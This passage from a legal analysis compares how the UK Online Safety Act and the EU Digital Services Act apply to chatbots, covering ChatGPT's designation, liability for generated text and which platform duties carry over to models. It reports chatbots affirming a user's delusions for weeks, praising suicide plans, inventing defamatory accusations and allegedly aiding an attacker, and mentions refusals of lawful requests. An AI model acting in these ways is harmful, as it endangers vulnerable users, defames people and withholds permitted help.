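A narrow reading also has considerable support. The user count that justified the decision covers only search. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the designation leaves most conversation uncovered. If someone asks ChatGPT which candidates are standing in a local election, the answer should fall under the designation, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strongest duties miss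 risks such as emotional dependency. The Commission had not published the full decision by early September, so these commentators were working from its announcement.

The Commission's earlier decisions also support the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. WhatsApp's designation is similarly based on Channels. Recital 6 may also support this reading, because it limits the DSA to intermediary services even where one forms "an integral part of another service" that is not an intermediary. But the recital is mainly about services such as transport and accommodation booked through an app, so it is uncertain whether it applies to two functions of one chatbot.

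Suppose the fifteen-year-old lives in Dublin. If ChatGPT searches the web to answer her first question, both readings of the designation cover that answer. If it answers her follow-up from its training, only the broad reading covers that answer, unless the Commission can reach it by another route. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, so the choice of reading would affect more than half of its answers.

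Article 34(1) may provide the other route. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be such a system. This seems the most practical solution, because the same model can write answers with or without a web search. If OpenAI finds that its model gives dangerous advice about eating when it summarises web pages, and retrains it to stop, the retraining will probably affect answers written without a search too. The approach would work less well for harms that arise only in long personal conversations without searches, since OpenAI could reply that they are unrelated to its search engine.

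### What follows for other chatbots?

On the Commission's reasoning, a chatbot that searches the live web is an online search engine even if it has fewer than 45 million EU users. It has the DSA's basic duties and must publish its user numbers, but the strictest tier of rules does not apply to it. For example, DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page reports about 0.6 million monthly EU users for Duck.ai, its chatbot service, and 22.2 million for its ordinary search engine. Like OpenAI, DuckDuckGo bases the chatbot figure only on queries that involve web search.

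Only online platforms and search engines can enter the top tier, so a standalone chatbot (a), such as a companion app without search or public sharing, would stay outside it even with 100 million users. At most, the app is a host for the conversations its users save, and that status would not clearly cover anything the model writes. If a court accepted the functional argument, the app might count as a search engine, but that argument is weakest for companion apps because people who want company are mostly not looking for information.

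An app built around user-made characters (d) is probably an online platform, and could enter the top tier if enough people used it. When someone runs an open-weight model (e) on their own computer, the DSA, like the OSA, can cover the download site but not the model's answers.

A chatbot inside a service that the Commission has already designated (c) needs no designation of its own. The larger service must assess the chatbot's risks along with its own. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine, but that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems based on X's existing designation. Google's AI summaries are in a similar position, and the research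 group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data-access rules to study whether the summaries reduce visits to news sites.

A chatbot with a few thousand users may therefore come under the strictest duties because it is inside a very large social network, while a companion app with millions of users has hardly any. Even inside a designated service, coverage may depend on where the chatbot appears. WhatsApp's designation is based on its public Channels, so an assistant that answers people in their private chats would raise the same question as replies ChatGPT writes without searching the web.

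## Who answers in law for what a model writes?

A chatbot covered by the OSA or the DSA can give a dangerous reply without anybody breaching a duty. Much depends on whether the reply is illegal, which is hard to say when an offence requires intent and a model generated the words. It also matters whether the company can use the rule that protects hosts from liability for what their users store.

### Illegal content and intention

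Section 59 of the OSA defines illegal content as content that "amounts to a relevant offence". The offence may be using, possessing, viewing or publishing the words or images. Relevant offences cover terrorism, child sexual abuse, many other priority crimes and most other statutory offences against individuals. Under section 59(12), content from a bot or other automated tool can also amount to an offence.

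Many offences require intention or dishonesty, and in law a model can have neither. Section 192, in *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, requires a provider to treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available to it gives reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. This is a lower standard than a criminal court's. For example, if a forum user tells a suicidal stranger to go through with it tonight, moderators can infer the user's intention from the message and the user's earlier posts. Ofcom's *Volume 5 Illegal harms consultation* adds that services may remove more than the law requires if their terms of service make this clear.

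When a bot generates content, section 192(7) applies the state-of-mind test to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool". If the provider knows who actually controls the bot, it may have to consider that person's state of mind instead. Winston Taylor's lawyers think the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot can have the mental element itself, or whether its actions are attributed to the provider or the user. Section 192(7) narrows the choice by directing the provider to a person rather than the machine, but it doesn't define control.

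The rule works well for scam bots that outsiders run on a social network, where the platform can assume the operator is dishonest, but badly for a company's own chatbot. The company chooses the model, writes the hidden instructions and can switch the chatbot off, so it looks like the controller. It would then have to ask whether it had itself intended a crime. A chatbot company does not want its users to kill themselves, so on this reading a reply urging suicide would not be illegal content.

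There are two ways to avoid that result. One is to read "may be assumed" as a fiction in which the provider imagines a person writing these words through the bot and infers that person's intention from them. This suits the purpose of the Act, but it is hard to reconcile with the reference to the "actual person", since a company knows who runs its own chatbot. The other is to treat the user as the controller. Section 226(15), in *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions*, weighs against this because it gives control over generated content to whoever makes the tool available on a service. But that rule applies only to two subsections that help to identify a service's provider, so it is only a hint about how to read section 192.

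The problem arises mainly for chatbots that search the web. On a user-to-user service, section 59(14) limits illegal content to user-generated content. The platform's own bot is not normally a user, so its output usually falls outside that definition before the question of intention arises. The limit does not apply to search content.

Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, does not comply with EU law or a member state's law. The DSA has no counterpart to section 192 of the OSA, so whether a state of mind matters depends on the national rule in question. The definition also covers civil wrongs, so a false and damaging summary of a company's business can be illegal content even if nobody meant any harm. Such a summary cannot be illegal content under the OSA, because defamation is not a crime in the UK.

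### Three examples

A sexual image of a child is the easiest case. UK law makes it an offence to possess one, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph, and a prosecutor does not have to show why anybody made it. Someone who did not know that the image was on their computer may have a defence, but the image still meets the definition of illegal content in section 59, whoever or whatever produced it. It would normally be illegal under the DSA as well. The Part 3 duties apply only if the image is also user-generated or search content, which is why Ofcom could not pursue the standalone Grok service.

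Encouraging suicide is a much harder case. The offence in England and Wales requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, and an intention to encourage or assist it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot with web search that he wants to die, and it praises his plan. The reply is capable of encouraging him. But he is the victim, the company didn't intend to encourage him, and the model can't intend anything in law. The reply is probably not illegal content, although the same words from a malicious stranger would be. For this reason, some peers want Parliament to remove the intent requirement for chatbots.

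The man's age makes a large difference. The OSA treats content that encourages suicide as harmful to children whatever its author intended, and Winston Taylor's lawyers point out that this test concerns the effect on children, not who or what created the content. If the service has to protect children, it must protect a boy of 17 from that reply, but it may have no equivalent duty to him once he turns 18.

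When a model writes text used in fraud, there is often a guilty person involved. Suppose a scammer asks a chatbot to write a text message that pretends to be from a bank and tells customers to confirm their card details. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and the scammer has both. Once he posts the message on a social network, it is his content, and the platform can infer his dishonesty from it. The chatbot's provider has less evidence of dishonesty at the drafting stage, because a bank's security team might ask for the same text to train its staff. A separate offence of making articles for use in fraud could cover the draft, but it also depends on what the maker knew or intended.

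The result changes if the model invents the falsehood. A shop's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that she will get a refund if she first pays a fee. She loses money just as she would to a scammer, but there is no fraud because nobody was dishonest.

### Harm without an illegal item

Some conversations cause harm even though no single message in them would be illegal if a person had written it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him signals with their curtains. The chatbot replies that he is unusually observant and asks what else he has noticed. After three weeks of this, he has stopped sleeping and believes the whole street is involved. A moderator who read the conversation line by line would find encouragement, questions and a few factual errors, but nothing illegal.

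Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit with a similar theme, in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He blames a lack of safeguards. A lawsuit can't show how common such cases are. The alleged encouragement of suicide might count as an illegal item on some readings of section 192, but the weeks of agreement before it would not.

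The main legal obstacle is that agreeing with someone's delusion is not an offence, however long the conversation. Length is a smaller problem, because criminal law already has offences that consist of several acts. In harassment, for example, each message may be trivial, but the course of conduct is the crime. A provider could likewise treat the whole transcript as one piece of content.

For children, the OSA has a partial answer in section 60(2)(c), which covers harmful content that is not on the Act's specific lists. The content doesn't have to involve a crime, but the provider must identify a kind of content that carries a risk of significant harm. The Act has no such category for adults. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess serious negative effects on people's mental well-being, whether or not they have found illegal content, but a companion app below that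 tier has no such duty.

Civil law can address this kind of harm more directly, because a claimant can challenge how the company built the product. The clearest example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed her teenage son's suicide on an app where he talked to AI characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her main claims to go ahead. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that she had plausibly alleged a duty of care, based on the foreseeable risks of chatbots that imitate people.

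The court also held that the app was a product for product liability purposes, so far as her claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. Her complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. The company argued that free speech protected the characters' replies. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

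A second Florida case concerns harm to someone who never used the chatbot. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether the company could have known will be important in many such cases, since a dangerous plan may be visible only to someone who reads the messages together.

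### Does the host's protection cover generated text?

Article 6 of the DSA is the current form of the European rule that a host is not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about it. The UK has kept an older version in regulations from 2002. The argument that a model's reply falls outside the rule has four steps:

1. Article 6 protects a company that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request.
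2. The EU's Court of Justice limits the protection to companies with a neutral role. A company loses it by playing an active part that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it.
3. A generative model composes the reply, and the companies behind it have shaped what it tends to produce.
4. The reply is therefore not information that a user provided, and the company is not neutral towards it, so the protection probably fails.

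The argument depends mostly on the first step. Under Recital 18 of the DSA, the protection expressly does not apply when the information comes from the provider itself. The second step is more open to dispute. A company could argue that its software runs automatically and that no employee has seen the reply. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court accepted that automatic indexing and recommendations do not by themselves give a platform knowledge of illegal videos. However, YouTube was recommending videos that other people had made. Automation may explain why a company has not noticed other people's content, but content the company produces itself is still its own when the process is automatic.

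#### "The user supplied it"

The first defence is that the user's prompt is the real source of the content, and sometimes this is right. If a user pastes in a defamatory letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected, nearly all the content is the user's. The user's share is also large if they spend an hour tricking a model into repeating a sentence. But if a user asks whether a certain company is fraudulent and the model's answer is "yes", the damaging claim comes from the model.

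Even a very detailed prompt may not be enough to protect the company whose model wrote the reply, because Article 6 covers storage and the claimant is complaining about generation. If the user later publishes the reply on a forum, the forum can rely on Article 6 because it is storing something that a user provided, but this does not protect the model's company.

In September 2025 Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat a claim made by Grok's public account on X, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). Replying to a German user's prompt, the account had listed the campaigning group Campact among organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. Campact denied receiving any state money. The court reasoned that xAI ran the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there. It also rejected the idea that readers discount a post because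 AI wrote it, since Grok described its answers as based on facts.

The court issued this preliminary order without a hearing, and xAI offered nothing to support the claim about Campact. The court did not discuss the DSA, so it did not decide whether Article 6 could have protected xAI. Its reasoning relies on the account being public and may not carry over to a private chat. It also did not claim power over Grok everywhere. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* (2025) notes that the court took jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German users, not because Grok was available in Germany.

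#### "Other websites supplied it"

The second defence is that the model only summarises other people's pages. A regional court in Munich rejected it in May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had found that a search for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview beginning "Yes". The overview described them as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked them to businesses with which they had no connection.

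The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had put the results into its own words and structure, including advice on what to do. Above all, the overview contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. The court added that only Google could influence the algorithms.

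Google relied on earlier German rulings that a search engine has to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The court thought the reasons for that rule did not apply. A search engine can't investigate every page it links to, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages underneath. AI summaries, unlike search engines, also aren't necessary for using the internet. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no other website had made the false connection. Google also argued that users could check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can make the newspaper liable even if the article corrects it.

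Google therefore could not rely on Article 6. This is the most detailed of these rulings on the point, but it comes from a court of first instance in interim proceedings and concerns an order to stop, not damages. The finding on Article 6 may also have mattered less than it seems, because Article 6(4) allows national courts to order even a protected host to end an infringement. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anybody complains, since the publishers had complained twice.

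The ruling is less certain to cover an accurate summary of a false page. The judges' first reason, that Google's system had composed and organised the text, would still apply, but their more important reason would not. The injured person could also at least sue the website. An answer that ChatGPT writes from training alone is a simpler case than either, because there are no fetched pages to blame.

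### Section 230 and the American cases

The United States protects hosts more strongly. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service cannot be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A complaint can end a host's protection under Article 6, but not under section 230. If Google's ordinary search results link to a libellous page, Google can generally leave the link up in the US even after the victim complains.

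But the information must come from somebody else. The statute counts as a content provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. That phrase makes the argument about prompts weaker than in Europe, because a company can be partly responsible for a reply even if the user is too. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the law professor Volokh thinks the result would probably be the same under American law as in the Munich court, with Google potentially liable for its AI's statements but not for its search results. He and Jane Bambauer take the same view of section 230 in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

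American courts have mostly not had to decide this question. Quinn Emanuel found that the early chatbot cases depended on product design, negligence and ordinary defamation law. The court in *Garcia* did not rule on section 230. The court in *Bouck* came closer to deciding the question. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), it let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. At that stage the court was assuming that the claimants' allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow its ruling.

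When section 230 does not decide a defamation case, the outcome can depend heavily on the facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court reviewed the evidence and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce false answers showed it had not been careless.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a similar claim in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google argued that he had not shown who read the statements or what damage they did. It also argued that he had not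 shown that anyone at Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about their truth, which a public figure must prove.

Adams ruled only that Starbuck might be able to prove his case. Starbuck relies partly on an alleged AI output that put the number of users given false information about him by the AI at 2,843,917. Google replied that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on that output. Adams accepted that the output might be false but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. She distinguished *Walters* because she did not yet know what warnings users had seen, and because Starbuck says he wrote to Google twice before the AI produced the statements he is suing over. Google did not rely on section 230 and assumed, for this motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable.

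Complaints matter for different reasons in Delaware and Munich, but they may have a similar effect. A company that does nothing about a specific complaint is in a worse position, even where it was the author from the start. Acting on the complaint is harder for that company than for a forum host, which only has to delete the post, because a model may produce the same accusation again in different words.

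Section 230 may also have become less useful to companies that can still invoke it. In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon report that a federal appeals court ruled in a social media case in August 2026 that the section is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick objects that the section's main value was in ending weak cases early, before costs mounted.

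### More liability, fewer duties

A chatbot company does better in a lawsuit if the court sees it as a host, but it may do better with a regulator if it is seen as an author, because the case for applying some online safety duties is weaker when the words are clearly its own. The DSA's duties to accept reports of illegal content, explain removals and assess systemic risks apply to various kinds of intermediary, and a company that publishes only its own text is not an intermediary. Similarly, the output of a social network's own bot probably doesn't count as user-generated under the OSA, so the duties covering user-generated content would not apply to it.

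A company can be denied the host's exemption and still have the duties that usually come with it. A Munich court can treat Google as the author of its overviews, and Google must still assess their risks under the DSA as the operator of a very large search engine. Companies that offer only a standalone companion app are also unlikely to be able to use the exemption for their characters' replies, but they have almost none of those duties.

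Civil liability makes up for some of this. OpenAI won in Georgia partly because it had tried to make its model more accurate, which gives other companies a reason to do the same. Its warnings also helped it win, but warnings cost much less than improving accuracy, and the Munich court was not persuaded by a similar argument. Lawsuits also need a claimant who knows about the harm and can prove it. The Munich publishers could print out the false overview and show that it named them. The parents of the fifteen-year-old who asked how to hide skipped meals may never see the conversation, and she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its reply made her ill.

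Treating the company as the author has one advantage for lawmakers. Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments to make intermediaries monitor everything their users store or send, largely to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. That ban does not naturally extend to a company checking its own model's replies before it delivers them. A law could require such checks without making anyone search through other people's posts, although the filter would often need to read the user's question too.

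## Which platform duties carry over to a model, and which do not?

A parliament could extend either law to every chatbot by adding a few words to the law's definitions. Companies would then have to apply duties written for users' posts to a system that writes its own answers. Some of those duties would work with little change, while others would require nothing of a company.

The labels in the table apply only if the law covers the service. "Transfers" means a company could comply for a model much as a social network does. "Needs rewriting" means the duty's purpose still makes sense, but its procedure depends on a stored item that other people can see. "No object" means the duty has nothing to act on.

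| Duty | What a social network does | What it would mean for a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (OSA sections 9 and 26; DSA Articles 34 and 42) | Studies how its users and features expose people to harmful posts | Tests what the model produces and how people use it | Transfers, apart from the wording on how content spreads |
| Risk reduction (OSA section 10; DSA Article 35) | Changes its features, ranking and moderation | Retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, adds filters | Transfers |
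| Notice and removal (OSA sections 10 and 20; DSA Article 16) | Deletes a reported post | Uses the report to find and fix a fault in the model | Needs rewriting |
| Matching known images (Ofcom's codes) | Compares uploads with a database | Checks users' uploads and training images | Transfers for uploads; no object for newly made images |
| Statements of reasons and appeals (OSA section 21; DSA Articles 17, 20 and 21) | Explains a removal or ban and reconsiders it | Explains bans, and perhaps patterns of refusal | Transfers for bans; needs rewriting for refusals |
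| Recommender rules (DSA Articles 27 and 38; Ofcom's codes) | Explains its feed and keeps some posts out of it | Applies to a library of characters, but not to a single chat | No object for a standalone chatbot |
| Age checks (OSA section 12; DSA Articles 28 and 35) | Keeps children away from some posts | Keeps children out, or gives them a more cautious model | Transfers |
| Reporting child abuse material (OSA section 66) | Reports what it detects to the National Crime Agency | Does the same for uploads and generated images | Transfers, with gaps in the wording |
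| Independent audit (DSA Article 37) | Pays an auditor to check its compliance | Lets the auditor test the model as well | Transfers |
| Researcher access (DSA Article 40) | Opens public posts and some internal data to researchers | Lets researchers question the model and see usage statistics | Needs rewriting |

### Assessing and reducing risk

Section 9 of the OSA requires user-to-user providers to take particular account of their algorithms and of "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated". Rei-Anderson thinks this wording fits chatbots badly. The Act uses "algorithm" 22 times without defining it, and next to "disseminated" it seems to mean the software that decides which posts people see. A company that followed the wording mechanically could rate a dangerous chatbot as low-risk because each answer goes to one person.

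That criticism of the phrase is fair, but the rest of the section depends on the phrase less than Rei-Anderson suggests. Providers must also assess the risk that somebody will use the service to commit a serious offence, the features that raise this risk, and the effect of the service's overall design. All of these apply to a model that drafts scam messages on request. In section 26, on search services, the UK Parliament did not mention dissemination but referred to how a service indexes, organises and presents its results, which comes close to describing a chatbot that searches the web. One of the risks listed in Article 34 of the DSA is the "dissemination" of illegal content, but others, such as harm to minors or to people's mental well-being, can arise in a private conversation.

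Lorente and Gardhouse compare ChatGPT with social networks and search engines under each of Article 34's headings and find similar risks with different causes. ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to amplify a harmful answer, but it can fit that answer to the user's request and level of understanding. It also gives one fluent reply where a search engine gives a page of competing sources, so people have less reason to compare. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a report that visits to health information sites have fallen by 31% since June 2024. This is evidence that people are changing their habits, but not that they are getting worse advice.

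The timing of risk assessments matters more for a model than for a forum, because replacing the model behind a chatbot can change almost every answer it gives. Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act requires a provider to carry out a further assessment before any significant change to its service. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an assessment every year and another before the company adds a function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Both laws therefore already support testing a new model before release.

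UK law gives new services more time, allowing providers three months after launch to complete their first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026). The delay poses little risk for a forum, which is nearly empty on its first day, but a chatbot can give the same dangerous answer on its first day as it can three months later. A version of the duty for models would have to drop this grace period. It would also have to define which updates count as significant, since a small edit to the hidden instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour.

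The duty to reduce risk transfers best, because section 10 extends to a service's design. Article 35 also lists design changes and the testing of algorithms among the measures a company can take. A social network might slow resharing or hire more moderators. A chatbot company can retrain its model, add filters, switch off photo editing or interrupt very long sessions. The OSA's assessment of risks to children also covers features that affect how much children use a service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. A companion character that pleads with a child not to log off would be another example.

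### Reports, removal and appeals

Section 10's duty to take content down quickly achieves little for a chatbot. Deleting a post protects the people who would have read it later, but a private answer has no later readers.

The reporting procedure fits badly too. Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice should give the exact location of the material, such as a web address, but a private answer usually has no address that an outsider can open. Section 20 of the OSA lets parents report content harmful to their child, but this helps only if they have seen the conversation.

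Deleting images still has some value. A user can save a fake nude picture of a classmate and post it months later, so the classmate benefits if the company deletes the stored copy. In a May 2026 announcement, Ofcom mentioned new legislation that gives services 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. That is quick for a public post, but the person who generated the picture can copy it in seconds.

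Reports would be more useful as evidence of a fault in the model. A company could recreate the exchange, try variations of the question, correct the model and tell the person who reported it what had changed. The OSA's rules for search engines are closer to this approach than its rules for social networks. Under section 27, a search provider must minimise the risk of people encountering illegal search content. It has no duty to take that content down, because a search engine cannot delete other people's pages.

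The European Union's DSA gives users rights to an explanation and an appeal, which suit a person whose chatbot account has been closed but not one whose question was refused. Article 17 requires a host to give reasons when it removes a user's material or suspends the user. Articles 20 and 21 give users of online platforms at least six months to complain and access to an outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. These rights matter when a company closes an account, which may hold years of saved conversations. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user has supplied only a question, the company has removed nothing, and rewording the question takes a few seconds. A decision three months later that the chatbot should have helped with a history essay would come too late to be of use to the student. For refusals, a company could instead collect complaints, look for lawful topics that its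 model often avoids, and publish what it finds.

Section 21 of the OSA lets people complain if an age check has wrongly classed them as children. This kind of complaint carries over directly to models, because the mistake is the same whether the person wanted to read a forum or talk to a chatbot.

### Known images and new ones

Hash matching software reduces each uploaded image to a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known illegal images. The press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) notes that a platform can then remove a match without anyone having to look at it. The method can also catch slightly altered copies.

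Companies can use hash matching to check photographs that users upload to a generative model for editing, and developers can use it to check the images they collect for training. If a generated image spreads and somebody adds it to the database, other platforms can block further copies. But hash matching cannot detect newly made images, and Ofcom's *Statement* on detecting intimate image abuse says that generative AI is making this abuse more common.

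To catch a new image, a company needs a classifier, which is a model that estimates from the picture itself whether it is illegal. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching does because they measure how closely a picture resembles a category rather than a particular image. But they can check a generated picture before the user sees it.

### What Ofcom's November 2026 codes assume

On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament a new Ofcom code on proactive technology (software that looks for illegal material without waiting for a report) and amendments to four existing codes. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that either House has 40 days to object and that the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, gives February 2027 as the expected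 date.

More services, including pornography sites that host users' content, will use hash matching to find child abuse images, and platforms will also use it to find terrorist material. Platforms must permanently ban adults who share child abuse material, with some exceptions, and keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's feeds. Large platforms must also look for child abuse images that nobody has identified before.

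This last measure is the most relevant to generative AI, because the same kind of software could check the pictures a model makes. But the new code covers only user-to-user services, according to its full title in DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), and Martin reports that the measure applies only to content users share publicly. An image generator that shows each picture to one person would not have to use the software, even if the company already had it.

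The other measures also assume that a person has put an item where others can find it. Banning the uploader works if the uploader is the source of the danger. A ban still makes sense for a user who deliberately asks a model for child abuse images, and Murray describes the measure as covering users who "generate" such material as well as those who share it. But it does not help when a model gives harmful advice to a user who has done nothing wrong.

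Rules on feeds have nothing to apply to in a one-to-one chat. The nearest equivalents to a feed are the selection of web pages used in an answer and the list of characters an app recommends. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment under the DSA should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The existing rules would work well for recommended characters, which are much like recommended posts.

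Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. It said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for finding child abuse images, and it will consult on other harms in spring 2027. Chatbots mostly produce text, whose meaning depends heavily on context, so a regulator would struggle to prescribe one filter for all their replies. The regulator could more easily require a company to show that its whole system, including the model's training, keeps dangerous replies rare.

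### Age checks and reports of child abuse

An age check depends on who the user is, so it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the content. Under section 12 of the OSA, user-to-user services must use "highly effective" checks to keep children from the most harmful legal material, including pornography and anything that encourages, or gives instructions for, suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot company can respond to the result more flexibly than a forum can, by giving children more cautious settings instead of shutting them out.

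A service does not have to check ages for a type of content that its terms of service prohibit for everyone. On a forum, moderators enforce such a term against users. If a chatbot company's terms prohibit self-harm instructions, the company is partly promising that its own model won't produce them, but the model may do so anyway. A version of this exemption for chatbots should therefore depend on how the model behaves in tests.

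The DSA is less demanding. Article 28 requires platforms that are accessible to minors to protect them, but does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Article 28 doesn't apply to search engines, so an age check for ChatGPT would more naturally fall under Article 35, as one way of reducing risk.

Regulated services have had to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency since April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms*. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* says the duty covers new images, known images and grooming. A company that already reports an item to NCMEC, the American clearing house, should not also report it to the agency, because NCMEC passes on reports linked to the UK.

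The duty carries over easily to a photograph that a user uploads to a chatbot. For search services, however, section 66 of the OSA refers to material on the websites or databases that the service can search, and an image that the model has just made is not on any of them. Parliament could close this gap with a short amendment.

### Audits and researcher access

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the largest services pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor of a social network can sample reported posts and check what the moderators decided. An auditor of a chatbot would also have to prompt the model and examine how the company tested it. Since the company may replace the model a week after the audit, its procedure for approving updates matters as much as the results for any one version.

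Researchers would have less public data to study on ChatGPT than on a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two routes to data under Article 40. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. That public data may include billions of posts on a social network, but on ChatGPT it is little more than custom bots and shared links, which leave out nearly all private use.

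Access to conversation logs would fill the gap but greatly reduce users' privacy. Safer options would be permission to send the model large numbers of test questions, access to older versions, and statistics on what people ask and what the model refuses. The DSA's rule on advertising needs no such adjustment, because an advert in a chat is still an item that somebody else supplied. OpenAI has announced that it will sell adverts in ChatGPT across Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it will have to publish a searchable collection of them.

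### One request under both laws

A fifteen-year-old girl in Leeds who wants instructions on how to harm herself might ask on a public forum, where a stranger replies, or she might ask a chatbot.

The OSA covers the forum at every stage. Its provider must already have assessed the risk to children in different age groups. The stranger's reply falls into the most harmful category of content for children, so the forum needs systems designed to stop her from seeing it, and must either check ages or prohibit such content for everyone. The reply may also be illegal, because encouraging serious self-harm is now a priority offence, as DCMS notes, and moderators can infer the stranger's intention from what he wrote. If the reply is illegal, the forum must take it down swiftly once it knows about it. Under the new codes, the forum must also keep suspected self-harm content out of children's feeds.

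If the chatbot searches the web to answer her, its reply is probably search content. If so, the provider must minimise the risk of children encountering such material. It has no duty to take the reply down and, unlike the forum, no specific duty to check her age. The reply is probably not illegal, since the company did not intend her to hurt herself, but the duty to protect children applies whether or not the reply is illegal. If the chatbot answers from its training alone, the provider probably has no duty under Part 3 to prevent the reply.

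If the girl is in Dublin instead, the DSA applies. She or anyone else can report the stranger's reply, and the forum must deal with the report, but whether the reply is illegal depends on national law. Unless the forum is a small business, it must also take appropriate measures to keep minors safe. A very large forum must assess and reduce the risk to minors across its whole service.

If she asks ChatGPT, the main protection is that last duty, which applies to OpenAI from January 2027. OpenAI will have to consider how often its model gives such answers to minors and what would reduce the number. The duty concerns the overall pattern of answers, so one bad answer would not in itself prove a breach. As with the OSA, the duty is harder to apply to an answer written without a search, although OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a related system. A standalone companion app would have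 no comparable duty.

So the forum has duties about both the particular reply and the system that carried it, while the chatbot company has at most duties about its system. Duties about the system are the useful ones for the girl, because a model trained to recognise her distress and direct her to help might have prevented the harm.

### Does safety require reading private conversations?

Rei-Anderson warns that the duties on illegal content could compromise users' privacy if they required companies to monitor individual chats. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts that they would not mention in a post, and some would stop asking for help if they thought someone was monitoring their chats.

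One reply is that the company's software already has to process every question to answer it. This usually distinguishes a chatbot from an encrypted messaging service, which cannot read its users' messages. The new codes let platforms judge an encrypted group by its picture, description or coded terms, and Martin reports that Ofcom admitted even this may interfere significantly with privacy.

But processing a question to answer it is less intrusive than keeping a record that the user asked something suspicious. A filter can check a reply without storing anything. A company can also save flagged conversations, let employees read them or pass them to the police, and each of these steps is more intrusive. The filter provides most of the benefit for the girl in Leeds because it acts before she reads the answer. A law could therefore require checks on replies while restricting what the company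 keeps and who sees it.

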